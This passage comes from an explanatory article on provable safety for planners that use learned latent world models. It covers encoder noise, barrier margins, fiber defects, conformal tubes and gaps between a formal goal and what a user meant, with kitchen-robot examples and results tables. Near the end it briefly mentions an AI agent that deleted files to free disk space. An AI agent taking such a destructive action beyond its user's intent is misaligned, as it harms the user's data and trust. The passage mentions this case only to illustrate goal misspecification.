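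Plans from the optimistic model can fail, but if that model has no plan, none exists. With both models, a planner can sort problems into those it can certainly solve, those that are impossible, and those it can't yet decide. Warming the tea is in the last group, so someone would have to try it to find out. Aineto and Scala prove that both models converge on the true one given enough examples.

### When the encoder misreads a fact

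All these theorems assume that the learner sees every fact correctly, that an action always has the same effects, and that preconditions are simple lists of facts. The first assumption is a serious problem for a learned encoder, because the conservative rule drops a precondition after a single counterexample. Suppose the encoder gets "burner off" right in 99% of photographs, with independent errors. The precondition survives 100 recordings with probability

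0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With the 1,753 recordings the kitchen is supposed to need, the probability is about one in 45 million. With a noisy encoder, more data removes true preconditions, although it was meant to make the planner more capable without making it less safe.

Juba and colleagues believe that their method could handle independent random noise if every fact had the same error rate or the rates were known, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. They think safe learning is impossible if the environment is itself random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, because the learner couldn't distinguish a noisy precondition from a fact that merely tends to be true when the action occurs.

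Learned bits may well be close to that bad case. Their error rates are unknown and probably differ. An encoder that drops a relevant distinction also makes actions look random, since the same action can then have several outcomes from the same latent state. Practical systems such as pix2pred relax the rule to tolerate labelling mistakes, so they lose the guarantee.

Cautious preconditions may still help when the bits are learned. AMA3+, the earlier version of Latplan, used much the same rule for preconditions, and all of its plans were valid. Its less cautious successor found more plans, but some of them failed. The theory predicts this trade-off, although the theorems don't cover AMA3+, because it used a neural network to group transitions into actions.

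### Margins for continuous latent states

World models describe a situation with real numbers, so there is no list of facts to keep or drop. Proofs about them often use a barrier function B(z), which is positive where the controller may go. The controller chooses actions so that B never falls faster than αB. As B approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so B never becomes negative in the learned model, though this doesn't prove the same for the real system.

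Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out how much of it carries over to the real system. Suppose the encoded motion of the real system differs from the model's prediction by at most γ, and B changes by at most L per unit of latent distance. Then

dB/dt ≥ −αB − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at B = −Lγ/α, so B can't fall below that value. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 2, the lowest possible value is −0.05. The real system stays safe if every latent state with B of at least −0.05 is safe, so the designer has to leave that much room inside the safe region.

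The proof needs the largest prediction error anywhere in the region, which an average over test images doesn't provide. Lutkus and colleagues also count a latent state as safe only if every real situation with that latent state is safe. If an encoder records how far a cup is tilted but not how full it is, a strongly tilted cup counts as unsafe even when it is empty.

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues measure this second cost separately. Let h(x) be the true safety of situation x, and choose one reference situation x_ref for each latent state. The fiber defect is the furthest that safety can fall below the reference among the reachable situations on the same fiber:

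D(z) = the largest value of h(x_ref) − h(x).

Suppose h is the distance in centimetres between the tea and the lowest point of the rim. At a certain tilt, this is 4 for the reference cup, which is half full, and 1 for the fullest cup the robot might be holding. The defect is 3. If B is never higher than the true safety of the reference situation, then

h(x) ≥ B(z) − D(z),

so a barrier value of 4 guarantees only 1 centimetre. If 3 is the largest defect at any tilt, and prediction errors cost another half a centimetre, the controller has to treat 3.5 as its limit instead of zero. It also has to check that it can enforce the new limit. It will then carry an empty cup as carefully as a full one.

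Whether the defect is finite depends on how the missing quantity changes over time. Sloshing tea settles by itself, so a limited margin is enough. No margin is large enough for a hidden quantity that grows without limit, leaves no trace in the latent state and makes the situation ever more dangerous. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the defect is finite exactly when no such quantity exists. In a numerical example with a perfect latent model, they varied how quickly the hidden quantity settled. The barrier stayed at 0.5 throughout, but the true worst-case safety fell below zero when the quantity settled too slowly.

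They then trained 30 pairs of encoders on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. One encoder in each pair had an extra training term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The term lowered the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. After subtracting both margins, the bound could show safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. Prediction error did not predict this difference, since it was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the term.

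The 29-to-0 result concerns what can be shown with the bound, and nearly all the carts stayed on the track anyway. The result also depends on α: at a quarter of the value, only 3 of the 30 encoders passed. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defects from samples of the cart's true state. They offer these estimates as a diagnosis, not a proof, because the estimates can be too high or too low. Their encoders also received the true state as input, whereas a kitchen robot has only its camera and other sensors.

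### Probabilistic guarantees from images

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, replace worst-case errors with errors that stay within bounds at a chosen probability, which they can estimate from images. Their planner works in three steps:

1. It compares the world model's predictions with held-out recordings and uses conformal calibration to set an error region for each step.
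2. It carries these errors forward along the plan. The result is a "tube" around the predicted states, and the planner adds corrections that the robot will make on the way to keep the tube narrow.
3. It requires the whole tube to stay among states that a failure classifier accepts and that resemble the calibration data.

To keep the chance of leaving the tube below δ over T steps, each step may fail with probability at most δ/T. For 5% over 15 steps, that is 1 in 300 per step, which requires at least 299 calibration examples.

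The theorem guarantees that the real latent states stay inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ if prediction errors during use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The planner's search can break this assumption. Nath and colleagues reduce the risk by collecting varied recordings and keeping plans close to familiar data, but they can't rule it out. They also treat the learned dynamics as linear near the plan in their proof.

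Staying inside the tube keeps the robot safe only if the classifier is right about the states there. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately, on images labelled by the simulator's rule, and the theorem's 1 − δ guarantee doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.

They tested the planner in simulation, with about 35 runs per task and method. The table shows the share of runs that respected the constraint. The safety filter is their own implementation of the method by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy.

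| Task and constraint | Latent safety filter | Planner without tubes | Planner with tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limited joint angle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 37% | 69% | 100% |

The tubes clearly help on the harder tasks, but 35 safe runs out of 35 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Nath and colleagues also tried planning on real robot arms, but without safety constraints.

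In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues prove a bound that relies on recorded outcomes, not on the world model's predictions. If the ball starts where braking works and the filter brakes whenever it refuses an action, then one step takes the ball somewhere braking no longer works with probability at most δ. This holds for any encoder. But the bound is an average over all hazards, so a filter could meet it and still miss many of the hazards caused by the block. It also covers only one step. With δ at 2%, adding it up over an episode of 60 actions gives more than 100%, so the sum guarantees nothing about the whole episode.

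### From the formula to what the user meant

| Result | What the proof is about | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Latplan with Fast Downward | The model | The planner works correctly |
| Stern and Juba; Juba and colleagues; Aineto and Scala | The world | The learner sees every fact correctly; actions have fixed effects |
| Lutkus and colleagues | The world | The largest prediction error is known, and so are the latent states that no unsafe situation shares |
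| Mootz and colleagues, fiber defect | The world | The largest prediction error and the largest defect are known |
| Nath and colleagues | The world's encoded states, with a chosen probability | New errors resemble the calibration errors; the dynamics are nearly linear close to the plan |
| Mootz and colleagues, maze filter | The world, for one step and on average | New hazards resemble the calibration hazards; braking works |

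Each of these methods starts from a condition that somebody has supplied, so its proof doesn't show that the condition captures what that person meant. Stern and Juba's planner receives the goal as a list of facts. Lutkus and colleagues start from a given safe set, and Nath and colleagues take the constraint from the simulator. If the label "cup on stove" doesn't cover the back burner, any of these methods could prove that a plan satisfies the rule while the cup sits over a flame. Similarly, a proof that a plan reaches a goal picture also covers details in the picture that the cook never asked for.

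Hand-written PDDL also comes with no proof that a goal matches what the user intended. The agent that deleted files to free disk space is an example, though its user could at least read the goal and notice what was missing.

A mathematical proof can't close this gap, because the cook's intention isn't written down in a form a proof could use. The nearest substitute is a statistical guarantee based on the user's own judgements. Feldman and colleagues' warning system offers such a guarantee, because it is calibrated on the moments when a person stopped the robot. This brings the guarantee closer to what the person meant, but only where the person's judgement is right.
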